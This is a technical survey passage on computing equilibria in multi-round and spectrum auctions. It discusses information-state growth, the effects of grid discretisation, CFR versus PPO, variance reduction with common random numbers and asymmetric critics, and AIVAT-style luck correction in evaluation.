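Types enlarge the game far more than they enlarge each bidder's problem. Harsanyi's lottery over types has *k*^*n* possible draws, and the same auction follows each one, so the game tree, which contains every possible course of the auction, consists of *k*^*n* copies of the auction. But a bidder sees only its own type and cannot tell apart copies that differ only in its rivals' types, so types multiply its information states by only *k*. With 100 values and 100 bids, Auction A has 100 million complete paths, and a third bidder would raise that to a trillion, but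 each bidder has 100 information states in both cases. The rivals' types add noise instead, because the expected payoff of a bid against two rivals is an average over 10,000 combinations of values.

The number of situations can grow exponentially with the number of parts in a bidder's own type. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026) studies a sealed-bid contest for a company that is worth the same to both bidders. Neither knows its worth, but each receives several noisy estimates of it. With six possible worths and eight estimates, a bidder has 6^8, or about 1.68 million, information states in an auction that lasts one round. This count is also larger than necessary, because the estimates are equally reliable and their order does not matter. Only 1,287 different collections of eight estimates exist.

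The rules of an auction can also limit how much each extra round adds. In Naboulsi (2026), *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?*, two companies take turns raising their offers for a third, and both see every offer. Each raise must go to a higher step on a ladder of nine prices, so there are at most 2^9 = 512 possible sequences of raises, however many rounds the rules allow. With three rounds, the whole game tree has about 40,000 nodes, and the two bidders have 768 and 1,146 information states. But a strategy combines one choice for every information state, so there are about 10^537 pairs of complete strategies, far too many to list or check for an equilibrium.

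### A spectrum auction with one to seven types

d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024), in *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this growth in a model of the auctions that governments use to sell radio spectrum. In a clock auction, the auctioneer posts a price for each kind of licence and each bidder states how many it wants. Where demand exceeds supply, the price rises and another round follows. The auction ends when no licence has too many takers.

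Each licence carries a number of points in proportion to its bandwidth, and a bidder may never bid for more points than in the previous round. The auctioneer also refuses to let bidders drop licences they had asked for if this would leave those licences unsold.

The modelled sale has two bidders, one full licence and four lesser licences, each with 60 per cent of the full licence's bandwidth. It starts midway through an auction, when each bidder has been asking for three lesser licences. Their price has risen to $7.72 million each, which makes them more expensive per unit of bandwidth than the full licence at $12 million. A bidder may now want to drop two lesser licences, which frees 1.2 points, and bid for the full one, which takes 1 point. If both bidders try this at once, they ask to drop four licences in total, but the auctioneer can allow only two drops.

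The researchers compared two rules for choosing which drops to allow, which they call drop-by-player and drop-by-license. Under drop-by-player, which Canada has used, the auctioneer draws a bidder at random and processes its whole request. That bidder switches, the other keeps its three licences, and the auction ends. Under drop-by-license, the auctioneer puts the four single drops in random order and allows the first two. With probability 2/3, these come from different bidders, so each bidder loses one licence and frees only 0.6 points, too few to pick up the full licence.

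Each bidder had 1, 2, 3, 5 or 7 equally likely types, and its type determined how much it valued every bundle of licences. The researchers drew five sets of values for each number of types and combined each set with both rules, which gave 50 games. They ran two learning algorithms ten times on each game, for 1,000 runs in total. Games with one type per bidder had between 10 and 100 information states, and games with seven had between 500 and 700. Going from one type to seven multiplies the number of copies of the auction by 49.

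One of the algorithms was a form of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). CFR keeps a table with a row for every information state, and each row holds a running total, called the regret, for every bid. The regret measures how much more the bid would have earned than the strategy in use, and the algorithm plays each bid in proportion to its positive regret. Suppose a bidder in Auction A has a value of 0.8 and chooses among bids of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 with equal probability. If the rival bids 0.3, the three bids would earn 0, 0.4 and 0.2, and the strategy earns 0.2 on average, so the regrets are −0.2, 0.2 and 0. The version used here resets negative totals to zero, so the bidder plays 0.4 next time. If the rival then bids 0.45, the bid of 0.4 earns nothing, while 0.6 would have earned 0.2. Both bids now have a total of 0.2, and the bidder splits evenly between them. The researchers also gave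 later iterations more weight, which this example ignores. The final strategy is the average of the strategies from all iterations.

Plain CFR works through the entire game tree in each iteration, including every combination of types. The Monte Carlo version, MCCFR, draws the types, the auctioneer's lotteries and the rival's bids at random, but still tries every bid of the learning bidder. PPO uses a neural network instead of a table and learns only from the bids it made.

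PPO needed far more preparation. d'Eon and colleagues tried 60 random combinations of settings and kept the best one. Many of the combinations often ended far from equilibrium. Eight of the ten best used a network that applies the same calculation to every bundle of licences, so it does not have to learn about each bundle separately.

The researchers made small changes to both algorithms to make them more reliable. When two bids led to the same payoff, a small penalty during training favoured the more straightforward one. In MCCFR, the rival made a random bid 1 per cent of the time so that the learner would not depend on perfect coordination. After training, they rounded each policy to its most probable bid, so that checking it took much less computation.

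Of the 1,000 runs, 904 ended with a NashConv of exactly zero, meaning they had found an equilibrium. Another 72 came within 0.1 of an equilibrium, and the researchers discarded the other 24.

With one type per bidder, the two rules gave the same auction lengths and revenues in most games. Each bidder knew the other's values and, in equilibrium, its strategy, so it knew when the other would switch and could avoid switching in the same round. The order in which the auctioneer processed drops therefore made no difference. With two types, the results were mixed.

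With three or more types, a bidder could no longer be sure what its rival would do. Under drop-by-player, both bidders sometimes tried to switch at once, and the lottery decided the outcome. Under drop-by-license, a clash was so unattractive that bidders avoided it in every equilibrium the algorithms found. The auction could then last longer, with higher revenue and lower total value to the bidders. A model with a single type, which takes the least computation to solve, would not have shown this effect of the rule change.

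A model with fixed behaviour would also have been misleading. When each bidder asked for whatever was most profitable at current prices, auctions were equally long under both rules, and drop-by-player raised more revenue. Such bidders ignore the risk that the auctioneer will process only half of a switch.

The researchers then added a third bidder and a fifth lesser licence, and gave each bidder three types. The games grew to between 8,000 and 40,000 information states, even though they had raised the price step from 5 to 20 per cent to shorten the games. MCCFR still did well in the 46 of its 100 runs where the check for equilibrium finished within an hour. Of those, 36 had a NashConv of zero and none exceeded 0.03. Of the 37 PPO runs the researchers could check, almost all had a NashConv above 3 and most were above 10. They suspect that PPO needed new settings for the larger games.

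With three bidders, the effect of the rules also reversed, and drop-by-player gave longer auctions, higher revenue and higher total value. The third bidder may not be the only cause, since the price step and the number of licences also changed, but the result for two bidders does not carry over to larger auctions.

### Merging states that call for the same bid

Some information states differ only in ways that cannot affect the best bid, so a solver can merge them without loss. An early example is *Approximating Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Incomplete Information and Multi-Unit Demand* (Greenwald, Sodomka and Li, 2012), which studies auctions that sell one item per round to bidders who may want several. For each type, the paper models one bidder's decision problem against rivals with fixed strategies, using the full history as the state, and then merges states in two ways.

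First, a bidder who lost with a bid of 0.2 and one who lost with 0.3 have learned the same thing from an announced price of 0.5, so the solver can discard the losing bid. In the example with 100 levels, this alone reduces the count for round four from 10^14 to 10^8. Second, if all rivals draw their types from the same distribution, the solver can ignore which rival won each item and track only whether the same rival won more than once. With ten bidders and three rounds, this reduces the 1,000 possible sequences of winners to 15, and the number stays at 15 however many more bidders join.

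Their algorithm alternates between predicting rivals' bids and finding the best reply to them. It divides values into levels, simulates many auctions in which everyone follows the current strategy, and counts how often each highest rival bid occurs in each state. It uses these counts instead of calculating beliefs by Bayes' rule, which would take too long. The algorithm then works backwards from the last round to find the best reply, makes that reply everyone's new strategy, and repeats.

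Greenwald and colleagues tested the procedure on three two-round second-price auctions with known equilibria. In one of them, they found a range of best replies to the known equilibrium, which they then confirmed on paper. When they ran the full procedure on that auction, it reached the same strategy from three different starting points, and a bidder could gain less than 0.01 per cent of its expected profit by deviating. A three-round version, which nobody had solved, needed more iterations, and the possible gain from deviating was within 0.5 per cent. The final estimates for the two-round auction used a billion simulated auctions, so even a small table can require a lot of sampling.

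The public belief states that Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken use go further, because they merge all histories that lead to the same shared beliefs.

### What a smaller game can get wrong

Other ways to shrink an auction change the game itself. The most common is a grid, which allows only certain values and bids. A grid barely lowers a bidder's expected payoff against a fixed rival, because that payoff is nearly flat around the best bid. In Auction A, a grid with steps of 0.1 lowers it by at most 0.005 against an equilibrium rival.

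When all bidders have to use the grid, the equilibrium can change. Suppose the bidders in Auction A may bid only 0, 1/2 or 1, and a coin toss settles ties. If the rival always bids 0, a bidder with value *v* earns *v*/2 on average by also bidding 0. Bidding 1/2 wins for certain but earns *v* − 1/2, which is never more than *v*/2. So everyone bidding 0 is an equilibrium, and the seller then receives nothing, compared with an average of 1/3 without a grid.

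With bid steps of 1/4, bidders with values below 1/3 bid 0, the rest bid 1/4, and the seller receives 2/9 on average. With steps of 1/10, the seller receives about 0.314. Competition is weaker on a coarse grid because a bidder has to pay a whole step more to beat a rival who bids the same amount.

Naboulsi ran into this kind of error in the due-diligence model. In one version with five bid levels, a bidder with two estimates of the company's worth earned 0.12 less than a bidder with one. With 9 and 17 levels over the same range, the second estimate raised profit by 0.07 to 0.10. The five-level result had looked like a real strategic effect, since better information can change how a rival bids.

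A coarse grid of price levels can also miss equilibria. In the takeover game with alternating offers, Naboulsi found one equilibrium in which the first bidder opens with a high offer and the rival gives up a third of the time, and another in which the first bidder opens low and the rival almost never gives up. Both appeared with nine or thirteen price levels, but only the one with the high opening offer appeared with seven.

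Finer grids tend to help learners that follow the gradient of their payoffs. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (Bürgermeister, 2026) studies the set of outcomes that such learners can reach in first-price auctions with a grid. In many cases, as the steps get smaller, this set shrinks towards the single equilibrium of the auction without a grid. But a finer grid needs a larger table. Halving the steps for both values and prices multiplies the number of information states in round four by sixteen.

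Shortening an auction reduces the number of situations the most, because the number of rounds is the exponent. d'Eon and colleagues recommend setting opening prices and price steps so that a model auction lasts at most ten rounds. They argue that this loses little, since bidders in real spectrum sales often repeat the same bids for many rounds while prices rise slowly. They warn against stopping the auction at a fixed round and penalizing everyone who is still bidding. When they tried this, weak bidders could threaten to keep bidding until the limit, and stronger bidders gave up an item to avoid the penalty.

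A model can also have too few rounds to show how bidders respond to each other. In the takeover game, the first bidder may already own some of the company's shares, called a toehold. Economists have argued that a larger toehold deters rivals, because its owner pays for fewer shares if it wins and profits from a high price if it loses. Naboulsi found this effect with one round, in which each side moves once. When the toehold rose from 15 to 30 per cent, the chance that the rival gave up at once rose from 0.333 to 0.583. With two rounds, the chance was 0.333 for both toeholds. With three rounds, there were several equilibria with different chances at a toehold of 15 per cent, and the solver did not converge at 30 per cent. An analyst who solved only the one-round game would have reported an effect that is absent with two rounds.

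Another option is to limit bidders in the model to a few rules of thumb, such as repeating the last bid or dropping out. But the best bid may not be on the list. d'Eon and colleagues cite earlier work on auctions where bidding only for packages one actually wants is never optimal in equilibrium. In Auction B, a list without very low bids would rule out losing round one on purpose, which is the best reply to truthful rivals. As a compromise, d'Eon and colleagues suggest letting a bidder depart from the rules of thumb a fixed number of times per auction. If these departures raise its payoff, the list was too short.

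### Tables and neural networks

A table treats each information state separately. It can represent any strategy, but a bidder can't apply what it learns at a value of 0.80 to a value of 0.81, and it behaves erratically in states it has rarely visited. Khezr and Taylor (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-Unit Auction design*, compare tables with neural networks in sealed-bid auctions of several identical units. Q-learning uses a table with a row for each state and a column for each bid, and each entry estimates the reward that follows. Deep Q-learning computes these estimates with a neural network instead. Most of the six algorithms they tested learned to bid well, and PPO earned the most and was the most stable. These auctions last only one round, so they test how well a method handles many possible values of the bidder's own type, but not long histories.

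A network needs far less storage than a table. For round four of the auction with 100 levels, a table would need 100 million rows and 100 columns, or 10 billion numbers. A network with four inputs (the value and three prices), one hidden layer of 64 units and an output for each bid has 6,820 weights. It can be this small because it computes similar bids for similar inputs. Similar inputs usually do call for similar bids in an auction, but the network can blur sudden jumps, such as the one Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken found in the global bidder's strategy.

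Pieroth and colleagues train neural networks without a grid. In first-price sales with one more bidder than items, the bids that PPO learned differed from the exact equilibrium by 0.0047 on average with one round, 0.0054 with two and 0.0056 with four. The error hardly grew, while the number of information states on a grid would have grown from 100 to 100 million. But this was an easy test of memory, because the network only had to learn four fractions of the bidder's value (1/5, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2) and to ignore the prices. Their bell-curve policies also cannot represent a strategy that mixes a very low bid with a high one.

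Naboulsi timed a tabular method, CFR, and a neural-network method, PPO, on one-round contests of increasing size, in which each bidder receives a single estimate. The score was the difference between the two bidders' profits. Each method had to find a pair of strategies from which the bidders could gain at most 0.05 on average by switching to a best response. The table gives the time each method needed, in seconds.

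| Possible worths | Possible bids | Nodes in the game tree | CFR | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 2,005 | 2.0 | 193 |
| 6 | 8 | 15,811 | 31.9 | 238 |
| 8 | 10 | 56,905 | 155.7 | 278 (two runs of three) |
| 12 | 14 | 364,765 | 1,550 | target missed in all three runs |

CFR's time grew faster than the tree because larger trees needed both more iterations and more time per iteration. PPO's time barely grew because it plays the same number of auctions per update regardless of tree size, but it was never faster than CFR and it failed on the largest game.

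The number of information states did not cause that failure. In the largest game each bidder has only twelve, one for each possible estimate, so a table of 168 entries could hold a bidder's whole strategy. The tree is large because it also includes every possible value of the company, every estimate the rival might have and every pair of bids. Naboulsi chose PPO's settings on a small game and did not adjust them, just as d'Eon and colleagues kept theirs for the three-bidder auction. In both studies, unsuitable settings may have contributed as much to the failures as the size of the game did.

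PPO is more useful where CFR cannot run, as in the game with eight estimates per bidder, which has about 6 × 10^14 complete paths. Naboulsi trained PPO and a variant called PPG on this game, then trained a new opponent to exploit each finished policy. The opponent gained 0.071 against a simple bidder who ignores what winning reveals about the company's worth, but made no measurable gain against either trained policy. This test can miss gains below roughly 0.04, and probably somewhat larger ones with eight estimates, so it shows only that the policies are hard to exploit. Their success also makes sense because, roughly speaking, a bidder needs only the average of the eight estimates, which a network can learn to compute.

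### How far this is from real auctions

The largest of these games is still far smaller than a real spectrum auction. Canada's 2023 auction of 3800 MHz licences ran for 98 rounds, and 20 bidders won a total of 4,099 licences, according to *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (Jalili Shani, Joseph and colleagues, 2025). Even a bidder that could only say yes or no in each of 15 regions would have 32,768 possible bids per round. The paper also surveys the field and concludes that methods that learn equilibria still cannot handle auctions of this size. One of the larger recent attempts it describes is a 2025 study by Pacaud and colleagues, who used tree search to develop bidding strategies for three bidders and nine items and estimated the payoffs from 1,000 simulated auctions.

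Jalili Shani and colleagues do not compute an equilibrium. They assume that each bidder asks for whatever is most profitable at current prices, and they estimate its values from its bids in the real auction. Their simulated allocation came close to the actual one, and simulated revenue was 6 to 10 per cent below actual revenue. They then use the model to predict what would happen if bidders could promise better rural coverage in return for lower prices. This prediction is riskier than the good fit suggests, because they estimated the values from the same auction they simulated, and because in the experiment by d'Eon and colleagues the same assumption about behaviour led to a wrong prediction about the effect of a rule change.

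Mean-field methods avoid the growth that comes from the number of bidders by treating the rivals as one large population. A learner then responds to the distribution of bids instead of to each rival separately. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (2025) uses this approach to avoid the growth that occurs in other multi-agent learning methods. The approximation suits markets with many small bidders, but it would be poor in Auction B, where one rival's departure after round one greatly changes the auction for the other two bidders.

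An auctioneer can also reduce the number of rounds, which directly lowers the exponent. In *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero (2026) train the auctioneer instead of the bidders. Their bidders each want one bundle and accept any price up to its value, and the auctioneer learns which prices to post. They prove that always posting the prices most likely to end the auction immediately can be very slow. In their example with 100 possible combinations of values, this takes 34 rounds on average, while prices chosen to rule out half the remaining combinations take at most seven. They leave open whether training the auctioneer works for large spectrum auctions, and they do not consider bidders who would change their answers to influence later prices.

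## How much do opponents' random types obscure the effect of a bid?

Rewards are noisy even for a bidder who has nothing to remember and only one information state to learn. Suppose the learner in Auction A always has a value of 0.5 and its rival bids half its own value. The learner's best bid, 0.25, wins half the time and gains 0.25 when it wins, for an average of 0.125. The standard deviation of the payoff, which measures how far single results typically lie from the average, is also 0.125. A bid of 0.20 wins 40 per cent of the time and gains 0.30 when it wins, for an average of 0.120 and a standard deviation of 0.147. The better bid earns only 0.005 more on average, a twenty-fifth of the standard deviation of its payoff.

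If the learner plays each bid in *n* separate auctions and compares the average payoffs, the difference has variance (0.0156 + 0.0216)/*n*, and its standard error is the square root of that. For a true difference of 0.005 to be at least two standard errors, a common threshold, the standard error must be at most 0.0025, which takes about 6,000 auctions per bid. A bid that misses the best one by δ earns 2δ² less on average, so halving δ multiplies the number of auctions needed by about 16. Telling 0.24 from 0.25 takes about 3.2 million auctions per bid.

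A learner that confuses those two bids loses only 0.0002 per auction. Noise does more damage in algorithms that approach an equilibrium step by step, because each step builds on the estimates from the last. *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification* (2018) presents the one-round algorithm that Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken later extended to sequential auctions. The algorithm computes best bids at a limited number of values and measures its result by the largest utility loss at any value. One bad estimate can therefore spoil an otherwise good strategy, and computing bids at more values can make the result less accurate.

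### The learner's luck and the rival's luck

In the full Auction A, the learner's own value also changes from one auction to the next. The law of total variance splits the variance of the reward into the variance of the average reward across the learner's values and the average variance that remains once its value is fixed. In equilibrium, a bidder with value *v* wins with probability *v* and gains *v*/2 when it wins.

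- The total variance is 1/16 − 1/36 = 0.0347.
- The variance of *v*²/2, the average reward for each value, is 1/45 = 0.0222. This part comes from the learner's own type.
- The average of *v*(1 − *v*) × *v*²/4, the variance that remains for each value, is 1/80 = 0.0125. This part comes from the rival's type.

Almost two thirds of the variance therefore comes from the random draws of the learner's own value. An ordinary critic, which receives that value as input, removes this part (0.0222). Even a perfectly trained one leaves the other 0.0125, because it can account only for the distribution of the rival's value and not for the value drawn. Thoma, Curry and colleagues treat this remainder as randomness in the environment that the learner has to accept.

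### What more bidders do to the signal

With ten bidders for one item in a first-price auction, the equilibrium bid is nine tenths of a bidder's value. A learner with a value of 0.5 bids 0.45 and gains 0.05 if it wins, but it wins only if all nine rivals have values below 0.5, which happens on average once in 512 auctions. Its average payoff is about 0.0001, and the standard deviation is about 0.0022, or 23 times the average.

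With ten bidders, the payoff varies less in absolute terms than with two, but its average falls by a much larger factor. Estimating the average to within 10 per cent (one standard error) takes 100 auctions with two bidders and about 51,000 with ten. With ten bidders, a batch of 500 auctions contains no wins 38 per cent of the time, and the REINFORCE update is then exactly zero.

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, prove a similar result for a simple cooperative game. Each of *N* agents chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, and all of them receive a reward of 1 if everyone chooses 1. A gradient estimate from a single round is zero unless that happens, so it points in the right direction with probability 1/2^*N*, or once in 1,024 rounds for ten agents. Here too the variance falls as *N* grows, but the average gradient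 falls faster. (The proposition itself rewards any unanimous choice. In that version the true gradient at the starting point is zero, because the two unanimous outcomes cancel, so the proof rewards only all ones.)

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, compare two gradient estimates for one agent among *n*. A decentralised estimate weights each of the agent's actions by its expected return, averaged over what the others might do. A centralised estimate uses the expected return of the actions that all the agents actually took. Both are correct on average, but the centralised one also carries noise from the other agents' choices. The paper proves that its extra variance is at most

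(*n* − 1)(ε*B*)²/(1 − γ²).

*B* is the largest size of the gradient of the agent's log-probability, ε is the most that any one agent's action can change the expected return relative to its average, and γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. The bound grows in proportion to *n* − 1, the number of other agents. The paper also proves that this factor disappears if the agent subtracts a *counterfactual baseline*, the average return over its own possible actions with everyone else's actions held fixed.

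These theorems assume exact critics, a shared reward and a state that all agents can observe, so they do not cover auctions directly. They also concern noise from agents who choose actions at random, while a bidder in equilibrium follows a fixed rule. However, the learner in Auction A cannot distinguish a rival who draws a value and bids half of it from one who picks a random bid between 0 and 1/2.

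*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) builds on this work and approximates the variance as the agent's own exploration noise plus *N* − 1 equal contributions from the other agents. The paper confirms this linear growth in a congestion game and concludes that batches must grow in proportion to the number of agents. In a single-item auction the noise builds up differently, because only the highest rival bid affects the learner's payoff and extra rivals mainly make wins rare.

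### Larger batches and better draws

The simplest remedy is to average over more auctions, which reduces the variance in proportion to the batch size, but memory limits how large the batch can be. *Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets* (Kohring, Pieroth and Bichler, 2023) describes an earlier method that adds random noise to the weights of the bidding network instead of to the bids. Its estimates vary less than those of REINFORCE, but each update has to evaluate 64 altered networks. The method runs them one after another to leave memory for a large batch, and an update takes about 0.16 seconds in a small single-item auction. A method that calculates the gradient from a smoothed version of the auction takes 0.01 seconds but introduces some bias.

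The number of sampled auctions also limits how precisely researchers can evaluate a finished policy. Thoma, Curry and colleagues evaluate their policies on 4,000 sampled sets of types. In Auction B against truthful rivals, remembering the price raises the average payoff by about 0.005. If two policies each played a separate sample of 4,000 auctions, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 0.0044, so this gain would be hard to distinguish from chance.

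Using the same rival draws for both bids makes a comparison much more efficient. Statisticians call this *common random numbers*. For the bids of 0.25 and 0.20, there are only three cases:

- The rival bids below 0.20 (40 per cent of auctions). Both bids win, and the higher one earns 0.05 less.
- The rival bids between 0.20 and 0.25 (10 per cent). Only the higher bid wins, and it earns 0.25 more.
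- The rival bids above 0.25 (50 per cent). Both bids lose.

With shared rival draws, the difference still averages 0.005, but its standard deviation is only 0.085, so about 1,200 draws are enough instead of 6,000 for each bid. The reduction is larger for bids that are closer together. Telling a bid of 0.24 from one of 0.25 takes about 130,000 shared draws instead of 3.2 million separate ones per bid.

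Tests of the 2018 algorithm for combinatorial auctions used 16 one-round versions of the three-bidder sale with two local bidders and a global one. The target was a utility loss of at most 0.00001. The algorithm missed it with ordinary random draws, even with 200,000 draws for each estimate. With quasi-random numbers, which cover the range of possible values more evenly, every run reached the target, in 950 seconds on average. Adding common random numbers cut the draws to 10,000 and the time to 27 seconds.

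The algorithm also uses *importance sampling*, which draws only rival values that let the bidder win and scales the result down by the probability of a win. In the ten-bidder auction, it draws all nine rival values between 0 and 0.5 and multiplies the payoff by 1/512. Every draw is then a win and gives the exact average payoff. This requires knowing which rival values lead to a win. The paper works this out only for its three-bidder sale and leaves more general versions to future work.

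Importance sampling requires a simulator, or at least a known distribution of values and the rivals' strategies. Common random numbers usually require a simulator too, because a real sale cannot be rerun with the same rivals. A one-round auction is an exception if the auctioneer publishes all the bids, because the learner can then work out what any other bid would have earned. In Auction B, a different first-round bid could change who stays and what price they see, so the learner needs the rivals' strategies to replay the rest of the sale.

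### Expected payoffs instead of sampled ones

A learner that knows the distribution of the highest rival bid can calculate the expected payoff of every bid directly, without sampling, so the rivals' random types add no noise. The solver in *Computing Best-Response Strategies in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (2012) computes exact best responses to whole strategies. On Auction A it returns the rule "bid half your value" after one iteration, in a fraction of a second. This auction is especially easy because half the value is also the best reply to a truthful rival.

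*Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) applies the idea more widely. It restricts values and bids to a grid, where solving a small linear programme gives the best response. It solves auctions with risk-averse bidders, auctions for packages of goods, and contests in which a higher bid raises the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it.

Computing an exact average takes a lot of computation when the payoff depends on many hidden numbers. With *n* bidders whose types each consist of *d* numbers, the expected payoff is an integral over (*n* − 1) × *d* dimensions. In the three-bidder sale above, the integral has only two dimensions, and ordinary numerical integration is faster than sampling, according to the 2018 paper. In larger package auctions, only sampling is practical. Single-item auctions avoid the problem even with many bidders, because the learner needs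 only the distribution of the highest rival bid. If the learner doesn't know that distribution, it can estimate it by counting recorded bids, as Greenwald and colleagues do.

### Critics that receive the rivals' types

During training in a simulator, the critic can receive information that the policy will never have. Suppose the learner in Auction A has a value of 0.5 and draws its bids from a bell curve centred on 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The learner needs to estimate the gradient of its expected payoff with respect to the centre, which is 0.2. The table compares four versions of the update when the rival plays its equilibrium strategy. Each version multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of the bid by a different quantity. The last column gives the number of auctions needed for the estimated gradient to be two standard errors from zero.

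| Quantity in the update | Variance from one auction | Auctions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 12.0 | 1,200 |
| Reward minus the estimate of a critic that receives the learner's value | 7.6 | 760 |
| Reward minus the estimate of a critic that receives both bidders' values | 3.3 | 330 |
| Expected payoff of the bid minus the estimate of a critic that receives the learner's value | 0.18 | 18 |

The critic that receives both values predicts the average reward of the learner's trial bids against this particular rival. In a one-round auction, this prediction is the counterfactual baseline that Kuba and colleagues analyse. The critic's advantage over the ordinary one grows as the learner narrows its trial bids to fine-tune its policy. When the trial bids have a standard deviation of 0.025 instead of 0.05, the ordinary critic needs about 3,400 auctions and the better-informed critic about 740.

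Kuba and colleagues also derive the baseline that gives the lowest possible variance, which puts more weight on actions that the policy rarely takes. This matters when a rare action has a very high value. In the example above, subtracting the best constant, 0.105, instead of the expected reward, 0.115, lowers the ordinary critic's variance by only half a per cent.

Subtracting a prediction based on the rival's value does not bias the gradient, because the learner's bid does not affect that value. Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* for any random input that is independent of the agent's actions. In one of their experiments, an agent assigned incoming jobs to two servers. A baseline that accounted for later job arrivals cut the variance of the gradient by a factor of 50 and raised the final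 reward by 33 per cent.

In an auction with several rounds, the independence condition lets a critic evaluate a round-one bid using the rivals' values, which were fixed before the sale began, but not their round-two bids if those respond to a price the learner could have influenced.

Many methods also use the critic's estimate in place of later rewards, which creates a second risk. After round one of Auction B, for example, the update may use the estimated value of round two instead of waiting for the result. Baisero and Amato (2021) prove in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that this generally biases learning if the critic receives the true state but not the history on which the policy acts.

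Suppose the auctioneer in Auction B announces the round-one price only to those who placed a bid. A learner with a value of 0.8 facing truthful rivals should place a token bid, because knowing the price raises its expected payoff from 0.260 to 0.277. But a critic that receives only the bidders' values and the list of who has left gives the same estimate for round two whether or not the learner knows the price, so the token bid gets no credit and the learner has no reason to keep placing it.

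Baisero and Amato solve this by giving the critic both the history and the true state. For any history, the average of this critic's values over the possible states equals the value of the history, so the gradient stays correct. They tested it on eight navigation tasks that required the agent to gather and remember information, with 20 runs per method. In the two hardest tasks, the agent had to visit a "priest" to find out which of two exits was good, and only agents trained with both critic inputs learned to do this. A critic with the state alone matched the best method in one task and did worse in the others.

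They also conjecture that any state drawn from the agent's belief would work as well as the true one. This holds if the critic's estimate replaces the sampled reward entirely, but not if the learner subtracts the estimate from the reward. In the table's example, giving the critic a random rival value instead of the real one would raise the variance to 14, which is higher than with no critic.

A critic with its own memory of the history needs a second recurrent network. In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) prove that the critic can use the policy's memory instead. The critic also needs the state, because the memory determines how the agent will act and the state determines how the environment will respond. Together they determine the distribution of everything that follows.

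The experiment resembles an auction with hidden types. A drone learned to chase another drone, which followed one of four fixed behaviours chosen at random for each episode. Only the critic was told which one. A critic with the policy's memory learned faster than one with a separate memory. It did only slightly better than a critic with no memory, even in an arena where a wall could hide the other drone, so the bias of a critic with no memory does not always do much harm. The proof does not apply directly when the opponent is a learned policy with its own memory.

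Theorists have also begun to explain why extra information speeds up learning. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) compares error bounds for critics with and without the true state. The bound for critics without the state has extra terms, which arise when histories that call for different beliefs look the same in the agent's memory. The result covers only critics and policies built from fixed features with adjustable weights. According to *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), later work extends the method to critics that receive any additional information, which in an auction could be just the highest rival value.

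When rivals are also learning, their policies keep changing, so their values no longer determine their bids. Lowe and colleagues therefore give each agent's critic the observations and actions of all agents. In a cooperative communication task, agents trained this way reached their target in 84 per cent of episodes, compared with 32 per cent for the same algorithm with separate critics and 14 per cent for REINFORCE.

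All these critics need a simulator or an experiment in which the organisers assign the values. The finished policy can run without either because it doesn't use the critic.

### Correcting results for luck

Researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a finished policy, especially against people, who can play only a limited number of games. In 2015, the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against professionals over seven days. It lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to remove much of the luck from such results.

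The method uses control variates, which are quantities with a known average that are correlated with the payoff. After each random event, it estimates how good the outcome was for the player, subtracts that estimate from the final payoff and adds back the average estimate over all possible outcomes. This correction averages zero, so it does not change the expected payoff.

The correction works even when the estimates are wrong. Suppose the learner in Auction A has a value of 0.5 and bids 0.25 against an equilibrium rival, but the evaluator's estimates are calculated for a truthful rival. The estimated payoff is then 0.25 when the rival's value is below 0.25 and zero otherwise, which averages 0.0625. The corrected payoff is 0.3125 when the rival's value is between 0.25 and 0.5, and 0.0625 otherwise. It still averages 0.125, and its variance is 25 per cent lower than the raw payoff's. If the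 estimates were calculated for the rival's actual strategy, the corrected payoff would be exactly 0.125 every time.

AIVAT applies these corrections to chance events and to the random choices of any player whose strategy is known. It also averages over the private cards that this player could have held, weighted by how likely the player was to act the same way with them. The opponent would have acted identically in each case, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the opponent's strategy. In a million simulated hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 26.0 to 8.1 chips, so about a tenth as many hands give the same precision. An earlier method that corrects only for chance events reduced it to 21.3 chips. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports a larger reduction for DeepStack, a stronger poker program, and attributes such gains to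 better value estimates.

The evaluator must choose the value estimates before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, showed why with 10,000 hands played by the poker program Pluribus and human professionals. By tuning the estimates to those same hands, they made every player appear to win more than two big blinds per hand, when players regard a tenth of a big blind as immense. With other settings, they produced overwhelming statistical evidence both that Pluribus was a winning player and that it was a losing one. They also found that giving less weight to hands with uncertain estimates can reduce the number of hands needed by up to 43 per cent, although this may introduce some bias.

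AIVAT does not need a simulator, but in an auction it can correct for the rivals' values only if the evaluator knows them. The evaluator does know them in a laboratory experiment that assigns values to participants. In a sale between real companies, the evaluator usually knows only the learner's own value and policy. The evaluator can then still correct for luck in the learner's values and for any randomness in its bids, but the luck from the rivals' values stays in the result.

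## Why can following the reward gradient teach a bidder to bid zero?

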